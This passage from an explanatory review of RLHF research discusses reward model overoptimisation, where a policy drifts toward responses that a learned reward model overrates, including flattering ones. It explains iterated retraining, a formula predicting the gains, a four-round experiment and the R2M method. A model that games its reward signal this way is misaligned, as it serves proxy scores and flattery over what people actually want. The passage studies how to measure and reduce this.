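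The full procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the policies worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The method also shares the main weakness of ensembles, because the attacker gets no reward for finding a response that both reward models overrate.

### Asking for new judgements

All these methods try to guess where a reward model is wrong, but developers can instead collect new human judgements. In *iterated RLHF*, they train a policy for a while, ask people to judge its responses, retrain the reward model on those judgements, and repeat. The reward model then learns from the kinds of responses it will have to score.

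Gao and colleagues used their formula for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. In a single round, the policy gains d(a − b ln d) in gold reward. Now suppose it covers the same distance d in k rounds of length d/k, with a new reward model each time. Each round gains (d/k)(a − b ln(d/k)), so the total is

d(a − b ln d + b ln k).

The extra gain is b × d × ln k. Retraining therefore helps most when b is large, and it does not reduce the errors that affect a, such as ordinary noise. With the earlier illustrative coefficients, four rounds would raise the peak gain from 1.79 to 4.28 over the same distance.

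The prediction assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If each round could start afresh and reach its own peak, ten rounds would gain ten times as much as one, however good the policy had already become. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the formula must fail above some number of rounds, but they did not test how many.

#### Four rounds of retraining

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests repeated retraining, using a gold reward model instead of people to provide preferences. The researchers ran four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy, collecting preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round. They varied how the reward model used data from earlier rounds and how they initialised the policy each time.

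Retraining reduced overoptimisation. In the first round, the gold score became negative once the policy had moved more than about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at such distances, even when the reward model learned only from the latest 1,000 instructions, the same amount of data as in the first round. The improvement therefore came from using more relevant responses. This is good evidence that unfamiliar responses caused much of the original fall in the gold score.

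More data also helped. Pooling the judgements from all rounds gave the best results, while using a fixed-size sample of them was only slightly better than using the latest round alone. Combining the reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their parameters, was not significantly better than using the newest one. When the reward models had 160 million parameters instead of 70 million, the mean and minimum rules nearly matched pooling.

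The policy's starting point in each round also mattered, and restarting from the reference policy was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The previous policy had already overoptimised and its responses had become less varied, so a better reward model could not correct it. Starting from a mixture of the old and new parameters improved results on average but did not fix the worst runs.

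Most designs gained little after the third round. This agrees with the formula of Gao and colleagues, in which, over a fixed distance, the second round adds 0.69bd, the third 0.41bd and the fourth 0.29bd. The results for starting points fit the formula less well, because it describes a policy that continues from where it stopped, and that design failed. The study did not fit the formula to its data, so it is not a direct test.

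Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every design. The gold model also supplied all the new labels, so the experiment can't show whether retraining helps with the judges' own errors.

#### A reward model that follows the policy

Collecting new judgements at every training step would be too expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper way to keep the reward model up to date, called R2M. The reward model takes as input both the text and the policy's *hidden states*, the numbers that the policy computes internally while processing a response. These states change with the policy, so they can give the reward model some information about how the policy has changed.

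A small added component extracts information from the hidden states and mixes it with the reward model's own representation of the text. The mixture starts with the text alone and gives the hidden states more weight as training proceeds. After each policy update, the researchers update only this component and the reward model's final scoring layer. For each prompt, they train the reward model to prefer the response it scored highest to the one it scored lowest. Late in training, the responses become similar and their scores nearly equal, so an extra term in the loss spreads the scores within each prompt's group of responses further apart.

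The table gives results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 policy on AlpacaEval 2, with win rates corrected for length, and for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy on summaries. All the trained policies used RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Fixed, with extra training on preferences beforehand | 30.5% | 67.3% |
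| Only the scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M without updates | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

R2M did best on both tasks, and its AlpacaEval answers were about 8% shorter than those from training with a fixed reward model. When the researchers replaced the hidden states with random noise, the AlpacaEval win rate fell to 25.4%, so the states carried useful information. The reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% after training with the Llama policy.

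However, R2M cannot replace new judgements, because the reward model learns from its own rankings. If it wrongly scores a flattering response highest, the update strengthens that preference. Updating only the scoring layer in a similar way made the summaries worse than leaving the reward model unchanged, which suggests the risk is real. Huang and colleagues also found that R2M let the policy move further from the reference policy, which they interpret as resistance to overoptimisation because the final win rates were higher. They did not track a gold score throughout training, so their results do not show whether R2M prevents the eventual fall in true reward or only delays it.
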